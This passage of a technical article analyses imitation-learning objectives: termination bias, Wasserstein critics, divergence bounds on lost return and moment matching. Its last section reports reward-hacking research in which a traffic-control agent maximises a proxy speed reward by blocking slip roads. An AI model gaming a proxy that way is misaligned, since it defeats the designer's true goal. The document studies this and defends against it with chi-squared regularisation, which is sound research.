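The divergence behind this reward is the chi-squared divergence from the expert to the equal mixture of expert and policy. It is at most 1, even if the expert and policy distributions don't overlap, whereas the ordinary chi-squared divergence can be infinite. The bound is useful because an unbounded divergence gives an unbounded reward, which makes training unstable. (The paper's main text puts the limit at one half, but its proof gives 1 in the conventional scaling.)

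The formula u f′(u) − f(u) gives the policy a slightly different reward, r + r²/4. *LS-IQ* derives the same squared term from the fact that the penalty also depends on the policy, and describes an extra network to estimate it. This network made little difference in the tests, which is unsurprising when the policy nearly matches the expert, because r is then small and r² much smaller.

A bounded reward that can be positive or negative doesn't remove the bias by itself. If everything after a fall counts as zero, the agent receives a penalty of 2 for falling, the same as for any other single step that the expert never takes. *LS-IQ* instead assigns the time after an episode ends a value of r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is +2 in the expert's data and −2 in the agent's. At γ = 0.99, these values are +200 and −200.

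The clearest evidence comes from a simulated humanoid. With the new treatment, the estimated value of steps that end an episode fell to −200, and the agent learned the task. Without it, this value stayed between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In those runs, ordinary steps had an average value close to or below that of episode-ending steps, so the agent had little or no reason to stay upright. In a simpler task, a point had to reach a central area without entering a zone that ended the episode. The expert never entered that zone. IQ-Learn's agent didn't reach the goal consistently because the penalty for ending the episode was too small, but with the new treatment the agent succeeded.

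The value of +200 caused a problem in *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which used *LS-IQ* and depth-camera images to train a drone in simulation to fly between obstacles at about 7 metres per second. Episodes ended either at the goal or in a collision. With the original values, the drone received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. In principle, *LS-IQ* can distinguish the two endings because it attaches the value to the step that led to each. But a network that takes images as input may give similar values to views that look alike, which could extend the reward for reaching the goal to near-collisions.

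Kim and colleagues changed the two rewards given after an episode ends from +2 and −2 to 0 and −2. They also computed the value after the end from the formula, because estimating it step by step was unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues had found step-by-step estimation more stable, possibly because their reward after the end was learned and kept changing, while the reward in Kim and colleagues' drone task was fixed.

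Over 30 simulated flights per setting, the modified method got closer to the goal than ordinary *LS-IQ*, averaging 91 against 58 among sparse trees and 58 against 32 among the densest. (The paper gives these figures in metres, but the goal was 60 metres away, so they are presumably percentages.) Both changes were made together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Lowering only the positive value also brings back part of the bias. If the expert's and the drone's data count equally, an ending that both reach equally often is now worth about −100 instead of 0, so the drone has some reason not to end the episode even at the goal. At every tree density, it still flew faster on average than the three methods it was compared with. But the designers again had to choose a value to suit the task.

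### What each remedy needs

In the table, "restored constant" means that the reward was corrected by hand, either by shifting it so that it is zero when the agent matches the expert, or by giving the agent a reward of c/(1 − γ) at the end of the episode to offset a known constant c.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length episodes | A task that can continue after success or failure | Time spent on steps after the outcome is settled |
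| Absorbing states | Demonstrations that include their endings, and a way to add a state | The ending rule still gives away information, and different endings may look alike |
| Two-signed reward | A different formula | Pressure to quit while the agent imitates poorly |
| Restored constant | The right constant for the reward and the task | Pressure on length whenever the average reward isn't zero |

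Fixed-length episodes are the best choice for comparing algorithms, because they are the only remedy that also removes the information in the ending rule. A fallen robot stays in the simulation, and the discriminator has to use its pose to distinguish it from the expert, which was never in that position. With an absorbing state, the discriminator can do this from the absorbing-state indicator alone. Researchers who can't fix the episode length could measure how much this matters by training one agent with a discriminator whose only input is that indicator. The agent's score would show how much an agent can achieve by learning when the expert's episodes end.

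Absorbing states have the strongest justification for training an agent whose episodes really do end, because they remove the pressure on episode length throughout training. The other two corrections are easier to apply but work fully only when the agent already matches the expert. However, absorbing states need expert recordings that include the end of the episode, since the discriminator can't learn how the expert finishes from a recording that stops early. Kim and colleagues report that their way of sampling expert flights often broke the trajectories into incomplete episodes.

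It may also help to combine the absorbing state with a reward that is zero when the agent matches the expert. In the GoToDoor example, subtracting log 2 from every reward reduces the sum of rewards after the episode ends from 68.6 to zero. The red door is still worth 1.61 more than the others, but the agent no longer has to detect that difference between two much larger numbers.

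## Does a Wasserstein objective leave less to exploit?

The rewards derived so far depend only on the density ratio u. A Wasserstein reward uses the distance between state-action pairs, so it can guide an agent whose behaviour doesn't overlap with the expert's. But the agent can exploit this distance by behaving in ways that are numerically close to the expert's behaviour but have very different consequences.

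### A reward with a limited slope

A reward is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two pairs never differ by more than the distance between those pairs. Take any such reward r and any transport plan M, which moves an amount M(x, y) of the policy's occupancy from the agent's pair y to the expert's pair x. Then

E_expert[r] − E_policy[r] = Σ M(x, y) (r(x) − r(y)) ≤ Σ M(x, y) d(x, y).

The equality holds because the plan's totals are the two occupancy measures, and the inequality holds because r is 1-Lipschitz. The gap between the two average rewards therefore can't exceed the cost of the cheapest plan, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that the best r reaches this limit:

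W1 = max over 1-Lipschitz r of (E_expert[r] − E_policy[r]).

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) train the agent on the r that maximises the gap between the expert's average reward and the agent's. The network that estimates r, usually called a critic, replaces the discriminator and can output any number. As in f-MAX, the agent can close the gap only by raising its own average reward. Along every route in the optimal transport plan, the reward rises by exactly one unit per unit of distance.

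As with f-divergences, the guarantee covers only small steps. If the agent raises its average reward by g while the reward function is held fixed, W1 falls by at most g, and after a large step W1 may rise.

### When the agent and the expert have nothing in common

Suppose the expert always stops at 0 and the agent always stops x metres away. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every x except 0, and an optimal discriminator outputs D = 0 wherever the agent stops. The agent gets the same reward at ten metres as at one. W1, however, equals x, and the reward is minus the distance to the expert, so the agent earns a little more whenever it stops a little closer. (A real discriminator is a smooth network and may also give some direction, but the divergence doesn't guarantee it.)

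The same property helps the robot that steers only into the right lane, which gets no signal from any f-divergence. The Wasserstein reward is minus the steering value, up to a constant, so it rises to the left, and the robot gets a signal about the left lane without trying it. But the path to that lane goes through the obstacle. If the reward stays fixed, it also keeps rising beyond the left lane, and a policy that fully optimised it would steer as far left as possible.

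Xiao and colleagues compared their method, WAIL, with GAIL and cloning on nine simulated control tasks. They used demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each and measured the Euclidean distance between pairs. The table shows average scores on three of the harder tasks.

| Task (expert's score) | Method | 1 demonstration | 4 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (8,282) | GAIL | 355 | 2,043 | 8,399 | 8,432 | 8,411 |
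| | WAIL | 8,032 | 7,871 | 7,455 | 8,458 | 9,200 |
| HalfCheetah (8,777) | GAIL | −6,648 | 4,179 | 6,513 | 8,538 | 8,660 |
| | WAIL | 6,623 | 7,139 | 7,494 | 8,418 | 8,568 |
| Humanoid (8,267) | GAIL | 597 | 958 | 9,293 | 8,754 | 6,456 |
| | WAIL | 8,626 | 10,834 | 9,707 | 10,205 | 7,364 |

WAIL's advantage is largest with one or four demonstrations, when the agent's data are least likely to overlap with the expert's. With ten or more, GAIL is often level or ahead. This fits the argument about overlap but is weak evidence for it. Each score averages 50 runs of a trained policy, which doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The baseline also seems unstable, since GAIL's score on Humanoid fell back to 2,580 with 80 demonstrations. In addition, WAIL's critic had a slope limit, which can stabilise a discriminator with any divergence.

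### How close does the critic come to the true distance?

Programs can only approximate the slope limit. The most common method is a gradient penalty. The program picks random points on straight lines between expert and agent pairs, measures the length of the critic's gradient there, and trains the critic to maximise

E_expert[r] − E_policy[r] − λ E[(‖∇r‖ − 1)²].

This penalty allows the slope to exceed 1 if the gap grows enough to outweigh the penalty. If all the expert's data lie at one point and all the agent's at another, a distance d away, the best slope between them is 1 + d/(2λ). With the common setting λ = 10 and d = 3, the slope is 1.15 and the critic's estimate of the distance is 3.45. With d = 30, the slope is 2.5 and the estimate is 75. The critic therefore exaggerates the distance more when the agent is farther from the expert.

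Xiao and colleagues instead penalise the critic whenever an expert example and an agent example differ in reward by more than the distance between them. In the two-point case, the reward gap then exceeds the true distance by only 2ε, where they kept ε at 0.01 or less. However, the penalty applies only to the sampled pairs.

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a distance. With standard activation functions, the critic's slope then never exceeds 1. The slope may stay well below 1 because different layers tend to stretch different directions most. The critic is therefore likely to underestimate the Wasserstein distance.

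Limited data also cause error. Two samples from the same distribution are almost always some distance apart, so a policy that replayed the demonstrations exactly would get a better score than the expert would on new runs. In many dimensions, this distance shrinks slowly as the samples get larger. In the worst case, halving it in the 11 dimensions of Hopper's state takes about 2¹¹ (2,048) times as much data.

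These critics come from Wasserstein GANs. Stanczuk and colleagues argued in 2021 that such GANs work well even though they approximate the Wasserstein distance poorly. If that also holds for imitation learning, a high score for a "Wasserstein" method doesn't show that minimising W1 produced it.

The critic is least informative when the agent matches the expert. Every 1-Lipschitz function then has a gap of zero, so all of them are optimal, including functions that slope in opposite directions. The gradient penalty makes this worse because it still pushes the critic towards a slope of 1. Xiao and colleagues see it as an advantage that their reward remains valid after training, while GAIL's becomes constant. As evidence, they plotted both rewards for Humanoid on a two-dimensional projection, where theirs was much smoother. But a smooth reward can still be wrong, and training a new agent on the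 frozen reward would have been a better test.

### The reward's sign is still arbitrary

Adding a constant to r raises both averages equally and changes no slope, so W1, like f-divergences, does not determine the constant. A classifier has a natural zero, since log u = 0 where expert and agent are equally frequent, but a Wasserstein critic does not. Its outputs may all be positive in one training run and all negative in another, and they can drift during a run. Survival and termination bias therefore remain, and their direction is harder to predict than with a classifier.

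Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, ran an experiment that shows how much this may matter. They trained critics with a gradient penalty and converted the critic's output x into a reward in six ways. They tested these rewards on three simulated robot tasks with 1, 5, 10 or 50 expert runs. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1.

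| Reward | Sign | HalfCheetah | The other two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x), σ(x) and −log(1 − σ(x)) | Always positive | Good | Good |
| x | Either | Good | About as poor as random actions |
| log σ(x) | Always negative | Good | About as poor as random actions |
| −exp(−x) | Always negative | Good with one expert run only | Failed |

(The paper later says that x suits two of the three tasks, which contradicts its detailed results.) A HalfCheetah episode can't end early, so adding a constant to the reward has no effect there. If the other two tasks end when the robot falls, as many simulated walking tasks do, survival bias would explain most of the results in the table, and the positive rewards would have succeeded partly because of the tasks.

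Zhang and colleagues call x the "unbiased" reward because it equals log σ(x) − log(1 − σ(x)), AIRL's reward formula. But with an optimal classifier x is log u, whereas the Wasserstein critic determines x only up to an additive constant.

Applying the sigmoid keeps the reward positive, but the constant added to the critic's output then affects the size of the reward differences. If the critic's outputs lie between −1 and 1, σ(x) ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. If the same critic drifts upwards by 11, its outputs lie between 10 and 12, and σ(x) varies by only about 0.00004. The critic separates expert and agent equally well in both cases, but in the second the agent has almost nothing to learn from except a reward of about 1 for each step it survives.

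### A disaster close to a safe state

A Wasserstein objective measures how bad a mistake is by the chosen distance between states. Suppose a robot has to stand guard 0.2 metres from the top of a staircase, and distance is measured between its positions on the floor plan. One agent always rolls over the edge and comes to rest 0.2 metres from its post on that plan. Another stays at its post 90% of the time and spends the other 10% in an empty corridor three metres away. The first agent is 0.2 metres from the post on average and the second is 0.3 metres away, so a Wasserstein-1 objective scores the agent that falls as the better imitator.

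| Agent | W1 | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Always falls down the stairs | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Spends 10% of its time in the corridor | 0.3 | 0.036 |

W1 is lower for the agent that always falls than for the one in the corridor, because no 1-Lipschitz reward can make lying on the stairs more than 0.2 per step worse than standing guard, even if the fall destroys the robot. Jensen–Shannon ranks the two agents correctly, but only because the falling agent is always in the wrong place. An agent that spends 10% of its time on the stairs has the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as the one in the corridor. The f-divergences therefore ignore how serious a mistake is, while Wasserstein uses distance as a stand-in for seriousness and can rank agents in the wrong order.

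A designer could add the robot's height to the state, or give it more weight in the distance. This would help, but the designer would then be choosing by hand which differences matter, and imitation was supposed to avoid some of that. Even the choice of units affects the result, since recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes it count about 57 times as much.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a real case of this kind in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*. A robot arm had to put a brown block into a hole, and its reward depended on how closely its camera images matched those in expert videos. The agent copied the arm's movement to the hole but left the block behind. The researchers think the image network barely detected the block because it was almost the same colour as the table, so failing to grasp it hardly changed the distance from the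 expert videos.

### Learning the distance

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learn a distance from how the environment works. Their starting point is that a state may be close to the expert's in a straight line although the agent can't get from one to the other, for instance because a wall lies between them. Methods with a gradient penalty are especially exposed to this problem, because limiting the ordinary gradient ties them to the Euclidean distance. The new method, LWAIL, works in four steps:

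1. Collect 10,000 state transitions from random behaviour, 1% of the amount used later in training.
2. Train a network to predict how often an agent that starts in one state and heads for a goal will visit any other state. Part of this network, φ(s), summarises where state s can lead.
3. Freeze φ and use the Euclidean distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) as the distance between states.
4. Train a critic on pairs of consecutive states in this new space, and train the agent on the sigmoid of the critic's output.

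LWAIL learned from a single expert run with no record of the expert's actions. It averaged 99 across four simulated robots, where 100 is roughly expert level, but only 74 without the learned distance. Nearly all of the difference came from the two-legged Walker (107 against 62) and the four-legged Ant (91 against 41), while Hopper scored the same either way.

The mazes are a more direct test because walls make straight-line distance misleading. In a medium-sized maze, the learned distance raised the score from 118 to 145. When Yang and colleagues added noise to the starting position, the score was 143 with the learned distance and −17 without it.

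The learned distance doesn't help every method. When Yang and colleagues added it to WDAIL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, WDAIL's average fell from 90 to 53. LWAIL's reward is also always positive, which suits the three robots in its tests that can fall. Yang and colleagues report that the learned reward was more stable with the sigmoid, but the reward's scale, constant and sign all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

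This kind of distance might fix the problem in the staircase example. A robot that has fallen and can't get up has a very different future from one standing at its post, so φ should separate the two if the random data include falls. It would help less with harm that leaves the robot able to continue, such as bumping into a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues measured task scores and didn't test this.

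### Rewards that ignore the order of events

Some methods skip the critic and directly compute a transport plan between the agent's run and the demonstration. The best-known is PWIL, from *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2020). As the agent acts, PWIL matches each of its steps to the nearest expert steps that it hasn't yet used up. This greedy matching gives an upper bound on the true Wasserstein distance. An agent that lingers uses up the nearby expert steps, so it has to match its later steps to more distant ones. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, PWIL averaged 72, with large differences between training runs on three of the four robots.

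Later methods apply the same idea to video. They give every frame of a run equal weight, find the minimum-distance transport plan between the agent's frames and the expert's, and reward each of the agent's frames with minus its share of the distance. Without discounting, these rewards add up to minus the distance for the whole run, however long it is. So although the rewards are never positive, which would normally encourage the agent to stop early, it can't avoid the penalty by doing so.

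Their weakness is that the plan ignores time. Fu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a demonstration that shows state 1 twice and then state 2. An agent that goes from state 1 to state 2 and back produces the same frames in a different order, so its distance is zero. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which an agent that completes all the stages in reverse gets the same reward as one that completes them correctly.

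A robot that circles a track the wrong way visits the same positions as the expert, so every divergence between their position distributions is zero, including the Wasserstein distance. Comparing pairs of consecutive positions reveals the difference, but the Wasserstein distance can still be tiny. If the robot moves one centimetre per step, each reversed pair is 1.4 cm from its forward version. A robot that goes the right way but stays two centimetres to one side has a distance of 2.8 cm, so the Wasserstein objective rates it as a worse imitation than the robot going the wrong way.

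Fu, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TemporalOT, compares short sequences of frames instead of single frames, and matches the agent's frames only to expert frames from about the same point in time. They tested it on nine robot-arm tasks with two video demonstrations and five seeds. TemporalOT succeeded in 61% of test runs on average, compared with 28% or 36% for plain transport, depending on the discount factor. The time window relies on the agent and the expert moving at about the same speed. In one task, success fell from 94% to 44% when the demonstration ran at four times the speed.

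Huey and colleagues explain that TemporalOT goes wrong when the speeds differ because it makes the agent spend an equal share of its time on each part of the video, even if the expert spent longer on some parts than others. In one of their tests, the agent moved towards opening a door so slowly that it ran out of time.

Dynamic time warping, an older method for aligning sequences, handles differences in speed. It keeps frames in order and lets any number of the agent's frames match one expert frame, which gives the agent a reason to stall. Suppose a demonstration consists of three frames, A, B and C, each one unit apart on a line. If the agent reaches B and stays there, its waiting frames add no distance, and its final frame adds 1 because the method has to match it with C. If the agent continues to C through four evenly spaced positions between B and C, those positions add 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4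 + 0.2 = 1.2. Stopping at B therefore gives a smaller total distance than finishing.

Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA, tracks how well the agent has covered the expert's frames in order. Let P(t, j) be a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the agent's frame at time t resembles expert frame j. The coverage up to frame j is

C(t, j) = max{C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) P(t, j)}.

The agent's reward at time t is its coverage of all expert frames except the last, multiplied by how closely it currently resembles the last frame. The agent therefore earns little if it skips a stage and reaches the final position early, or if it stalls halfway.

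The test covered ten robot-arm tasks with one video each. The first fifth of each video ran at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. ORCA averaged 0.50 of the expert's return, TemporalOT 0.11 and plain optimal transport 0.04. These videos break TemporalOT's central assumption, so the result shows how much differences in speed hurt it rather than how well it performs in general.

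ORCA can still lead an agent to skip a step. In a task where the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it, an agent trained only on ORCA's reward pushed the bottle without the stick. The arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the grasp. If that credit were 0.7, the grasp took 40 of 100 steps and the push took 20, the agent would collect 0.7 × 80 = 56 by skipping the grasp and 40 by doing the task properly. Huey and colleagues avoided this by training first on TemporalOT's reward, which made the agent spend time on every stage. On videos that matched the agent's speed, this raised the average from 0.33 to 0.57.

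## How far can a policy stray while its divergence stays small?

Training usually stops when the divergence is small but not zero. The policy may still do things the expert never does, leave out things the expert does, or make a rare expert mistake more often than the expert does. Divergences differ greatly in how much of each deviation they allow at a small value, and in how much return the policy can lose.

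### What a divergence of 0.1 allows

Suppose a policy spends a share δ of its time on state-action pairs the expert never visits, and divides the rest in the same proportions as the expert. At every pair the expert visits, u is 1/(1 − δ), so forward KL is −log(1 − δ). It reaches 0.1 when δ is 9.5%, or 95 steps in a run of 1,000. The value doesn't depend on where the policy spends those steps, so a robot that waits in a side corridor has the same forward KL as one that spends the same time lying in a canal.

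Reverse KL is infinite for any δ above zero. If a program clips log u at −10, the measured divergence is about 9δ, so a measured value of 0.1 allows a δ of about 1.1%.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ [δ log 2 + (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) − (2 − δ) log(1 − δ/2)],

which is about 0.35δ when δ is small and reaches 0.1 at δ = 26%. Wasserstein-1 is δ times the average distance between the places where the policy strays and the expert's behaviour. At an average distance of 1 it permits 10%, at a distance of 10 it permits 1%, and at 0.1 or less it permits the policy to stray all the time.

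Now suppose the policy leaves out a share δ of the expert's behaviour and does everything else proportionally more often. The two KL results swap, so reverse KL is −log(1 − δ) and forward KL is infinite. Jensen–Shannon stays the same because it is symmetric.

When the expert does make a mistake, even rarely, none of these divergences is infinite. If the expert makes it in 0.1% of steps and the policy in 1%, reverse KL is 0.014, forward KL is 0.007 and Jensen–Shannon is 0.002. Chi-squared is 0.008 in the version defined earlier, which divides the squared difference by the policy's occupancy. The swapped version gives 0.081 because it divides by the expert's occupancy, which is ten times smaller for this mistake.

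The table shows how far the policy can go in each direction before the divergence reaches 0.1.

| Divergence | Time where the expert never goes | Expert behaviour left out | A mistake the expert makes in 0.1% of steps can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 9.5% | none | 10.0% |
| Reverse KL | none | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| Total variation | 10% | 10% | 10.1% |
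| Chi-squared | 9.1% | none | 9.3% |
| Chi-squared, swapped | none | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Wasserstein-1 | 10% ÷ distance | 10% ÷ distance | 0.1% + 10% ÷ distance |

These are upper limits, because the environment may not let a policy spread its remaining time in the expert's proportions. The robot that always steers left leaves out 9.5% of its expert's occupancy. Its reverse KL would be 0.10 if it kept those proportions, but it is 0.13 because all the freed time goes to the left lane and none to the goal.

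### Equal numbers are not equal amounts of training

Jensen–Shannon appears to be the most permissive of the f-divergences in the table partly because of its scale. It can't exceed 0.69, so 0.1 is 14% of its maximum, while the KL and chi-squared divergences have no maximum. When the policy nearly matches the expert, both KL divergences are about half of chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon is about an eighth of it, so a KL divergence of 0.1 represents about as much mismatch as a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.025 or a chi-squared divergence of 0.2. At these values, Jensen–Shannon is the strictest of the three, allowing the policy to spend at most 7.0% of its time where the expert never goes, compared with 9.5% for forward KL and 16.7% for chi-squared.

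We can't use either scale to predict how much training an agent needs to reach a given value, because that also depends on the size of the rewards, the learning rate, the discriminator and how hard the behaviour is to find. If one agent ends with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.05 and another with a reverse KL of 0.1, we can't tell which imitates better without measuring both policies in the same way. Under any rescaling, the entries marked "none" stay the same and swapped chi-squared stays strict about rare mistakes. Even if we raise its limit from 0.1 to 0.2, the mistake can rise only to 1.5%.

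### From misplaced time to lost return

The return a policy loses depends on what the true reward says about the misplaced time. The difference between the expert's return and the policy's is

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r / (1 − γ),

where r is the true reward. If r always lies between −R and R, this is largest when r equals R wherever the expert goes more often and −R wherever the policy does. The loss is then 2R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance.

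*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) combines this bound with known inequalities between total variation and the other divergences. The last column of the table applies the paper's results to a divergence of 0.1, with R = 1 and γ = 0.99, so returns lie between −100 and 100.

| Divergence D | Largest possible loss | At D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2R D / (1 − γ) | 20 |
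| Chi-squared, either direction | R √D / (1 − γ) | 32 |
| KL, either direction | √2 R √D / (1 − γ) | 45 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2√2 R √D / (1 − γ) | 89 |

Because of the square root, halving the largest possible loss requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The KL bound allows more misplaced time than the 9.5% found above because it also covers policies that shift time between two things the expert does often, which adds less divergence. If the expert goes left and right equally often and the policy goes right 72% of the time, reverse KL is only 0.10, but 22% of the policy's time is misplaced. With a reward of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the policy loses 44, almost exactly the limit.

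Errors compound in behavioural cloning, and Xu and colleagues show that the loss of return can therefore grow with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ). In their example, the agent chooses once between a good state, worth 1 per step, and a bad state, worth −1 per step, and then stays there forever. The expert chooses correctly 90% of the time and the clone 85%. At γ = 0.99, the cloning loss is about 0.0001, because the choice takes up only 1% of the discounted time. The forward KL between the two occupancy measures is 100 times larger, because it also includes the time spent in the wrong state afterwards. The clone loses 9.9 of return, close to the total variation bound of 10.

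The linear bound assumes that training has already made the divergence small, so it doesn't prove that adversarial imitation is better. Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on three simulated locomotion tasks, with three expert runs and three seeds per method. Cloning fell behind GAIL as γ approached 1, which agrees with the bounds, but it was competitive when there were many demonstrations.

### Rare states that cost a great deal

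Every bound in the table is proportional to R, the largest possible reward or penalty. Suppose an ordinary step has a reward of 1 and a crash has a reward of −500. An expert who crashes in 0.1% of steps averages about 0.5 per step, while a policy that crashes in 1% of steps averages about −4, although its reverse KL is only 0.014.

To guarantee from the range of rewards alone that the policy loses no more than 0.1 per step, total variation must stay below 0.0002. The KL bound requires a divergence below 0.00000008, and even detecting a difference that small would take on the order of ten million samples. If the penalty for the crash were ten times as large, the permitted KL divergence would be a hundred times smaller.

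An infinite penalty for visiting states the expert never visits doesn't help here, because the expert does crash occasionally. Wasserstein-1 gives a bound that depends on how steeply the reward changes with distance instead of on R, but a crash may be only a few centimetres from safe driving, so the slope can be very large. All these bounds still hold when some states have very low reward, but they don't guarantee anything useful at the divergences that training can reach.

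The demonstrations may not contain any examples of a dangerous mistake. If the expert makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps, a sample of 1,000 independent steps will miss it about 37% of the time. A designer who knows that a state is harmful should therefore penalise it directly instead of relying on the divergence to make the policy avoid it.

### Matching only what the reward could depend on

An f-divergence counts every difference between the policy and the expert, including those that don't affect the true reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, start instead from a class F of functions that the true reward might be. They measure

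max over f in F of (E_expert[f] − E_policy[f]).

A moment is the average of a function under a distribution, and an integral probability metric is the largest gap between two distributions' moments over a class of functions. This metric is twice the total variation distance when the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and the Wasserstein-1 distance when it contains every 1-Lipschitz function.

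If the true reward is in F and the largest gap over F is ε per step, then the true reward's gap is at most ε, so the policy loses at most εT over T steps. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper has 2εT because its discriminator searches functions half as large. The guarantee holds for any algorithm that makes the largest gap small, and it doesn't require the policy to resemble the expert in any other way.

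In the obstacle example, suppose F contains only functions of whether the robot has collided and whether it has reached the goal. The robot that always steers left matches the expert on both, so its gap is zero and it loses nothing, even though its forward KL is infinite. If there are pedestrians in the left lane, the gap is still zero because no function in F depends on the lane, but the guarantee no longer applies.

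In the extreme case Xu and colleagues describe, a discriminator that can output only constants always finds a gap of zero, however badly the policy behaves. They also prove a bound for rewards outside the discriminator's class that are weighted sums of functions in it, plus a constant. The loss is at most the gap times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by 1 − γ. States with large penalties are again a problem. If the discriminator's functions lie between −1 and 1 and a crash carries a penalty of 500, the absolute weights have to add up to at least 250, so a gap of 0.01 could allow a loss of 2.5 per step. A larger class can reduce the weights needed, but reliably estimating the largest gap over it takes more data.

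The states in which the program compares the moments also matter. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper uses a task called Cliff, in which one wrong action leaves the agent at the bottom for the rest of the episode. Suppose the episode has 100 steps and the measured gap is 0.001 per step. If the program compares complete runs, as GAIL does, every step at the bottom adds to the gap, so the agent can take the wrong action at the start in at most about 0.1% of runs and loses 0.1 on average. If the program compares actions only in the expert's states, as cloning does, a single wrong choice is averaged over 100 steps. The agent can then fall in 10% of runs with the same gap, and loses 10 on average.

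Comparing complete runs doesn't make the task easier. If the agent has the same small chance of falling at every step, keeping the gap to 0.01 over 1,000 steps requires that chance to be about 0.00002. In a task where the expert could recover from mistakes quickly, the agent could make them much more often and still meet that target. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper therefore describes tasks by a recoverability constant, roughly the number of steps the expert needs to get back on course after any mistake.

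Matching complete runs can also make the search much harder. In a branching task with four actions and ten steps, it can mean searching 4¹⁰, or about a million, action sequences, while choosing the right action separately in each of the expert's ten states involves only 40 options. So a bound on complete runs gives a smaller loss at a given gap, but reaching that gap may take far more practice.

### What a close match to limited data can cost

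The guarantees so far assume that the program has the expert's exact averages. With few demonstrations, it may match chance features of the data. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make a policy choose actions that the expert never takes in the demonstrations.

In their example, the expert always takes the same action, which sends it to one of two states with equal probability. It stays there for the rest of the episode, and only one of the states gives a reward. With 100 demonstrations, the split in the data typically differs from an even one by about five percentage points. If 55 demonstrations reach the unrewarded state, a policy that matches this split must sometimes take a wrong action to get there more often. The wrong action differs from the data at only one step, while the closer match between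 states lasts for the rest of the episode. Over 100 steps, the policy loses about 5 units of reward on average. A clone would repeat the expert's action and lose nothing.

If chance favours the rewarded state, the same procedure makes the policy slightly better than the expert, but no one can tell from the data which case has occurred.

In the paper, the worst-case loss over H steps with N demonstrations grows with H²/N for cloning and with H/√N for moment matching. The table leaves out constants and the number of states, so it shows only how the losses scale when H = 100.

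| Demonstrations | Cloning | Moment matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Cloning improves faster with more data because it makes no mistakes in states covered by a deterministic expert's demonstrations. Moment matching does better when the demonstrations miss many states, since it can learn to return to the states they cover.

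Replay estimation, the paper's method, combines the two. It trains a clone on half of the demonstrations and runs it many times in a simulator. Where the clone is likely to be right, these runs replace the noisy averages from the data. Elsewhere the method uses the other half of the demonstrations. Its worst-case loss grows with the smaller of H^1.5/N and H/√N, a rate that no method can improve on by more than constant and logarithmic factors in small discrete environments. In tests on simulated robots, all versions of the method nearly matched the expert on a task where ordinary moment matching made hardly any progress. The method needs a simulator and a reasonable estimate of where the clone is reliable.

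Sampling noise limits how far it makes sense to push the measured divergence down. With 100 demonstrations, the noise in an even split alone contributes about 0.005 of KL divergence. Below that level, a lower value on the training data may mean the policy is copying the noise.

### The case for chi-squared over KL

The strongest argument for chi-squared comes from research on reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward but badly on the designer's true goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a designer who has a proxy reward and a base policy with acceptable behaviour. The proxy correlates positively with the true reward in the base policy's own data, but this correlation may not hold elsewhere. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is a short commute. An agent that maximises the proxy uses its cars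 to block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves faster but the drivers behind those cars never get on.

Laidlaw and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. This is the swapped version from the first table, with the base policy in the expert's place. The theory behind it rests on a simple inequality: when a policy moves away from the base policy, the average of any reward changes by at most

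σ √χ²,

where σ is the reward's standard deviation in the base policy's data. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one doesn't contain the largest possible penalty R. In the crash example, σ is 15.8 and the swapped chi-squared is 0.081, which gives a maximum loss of 4.5 per step, exactly the actual loss. A rare, costly state still makes σ large. Keeping the loss below 0.1 here requires a chi-squared of about 0.00004, which lets the crash rate rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

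Now let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and let g be the policy's gain on the proxy, measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward is at least

(g − √(1 − c²) √χ²) / c

standard deviations. With c = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, the policy is certain to improve on the base policy once g exceeds 0.19.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later derived the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. Their bound is

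c g − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − g²).

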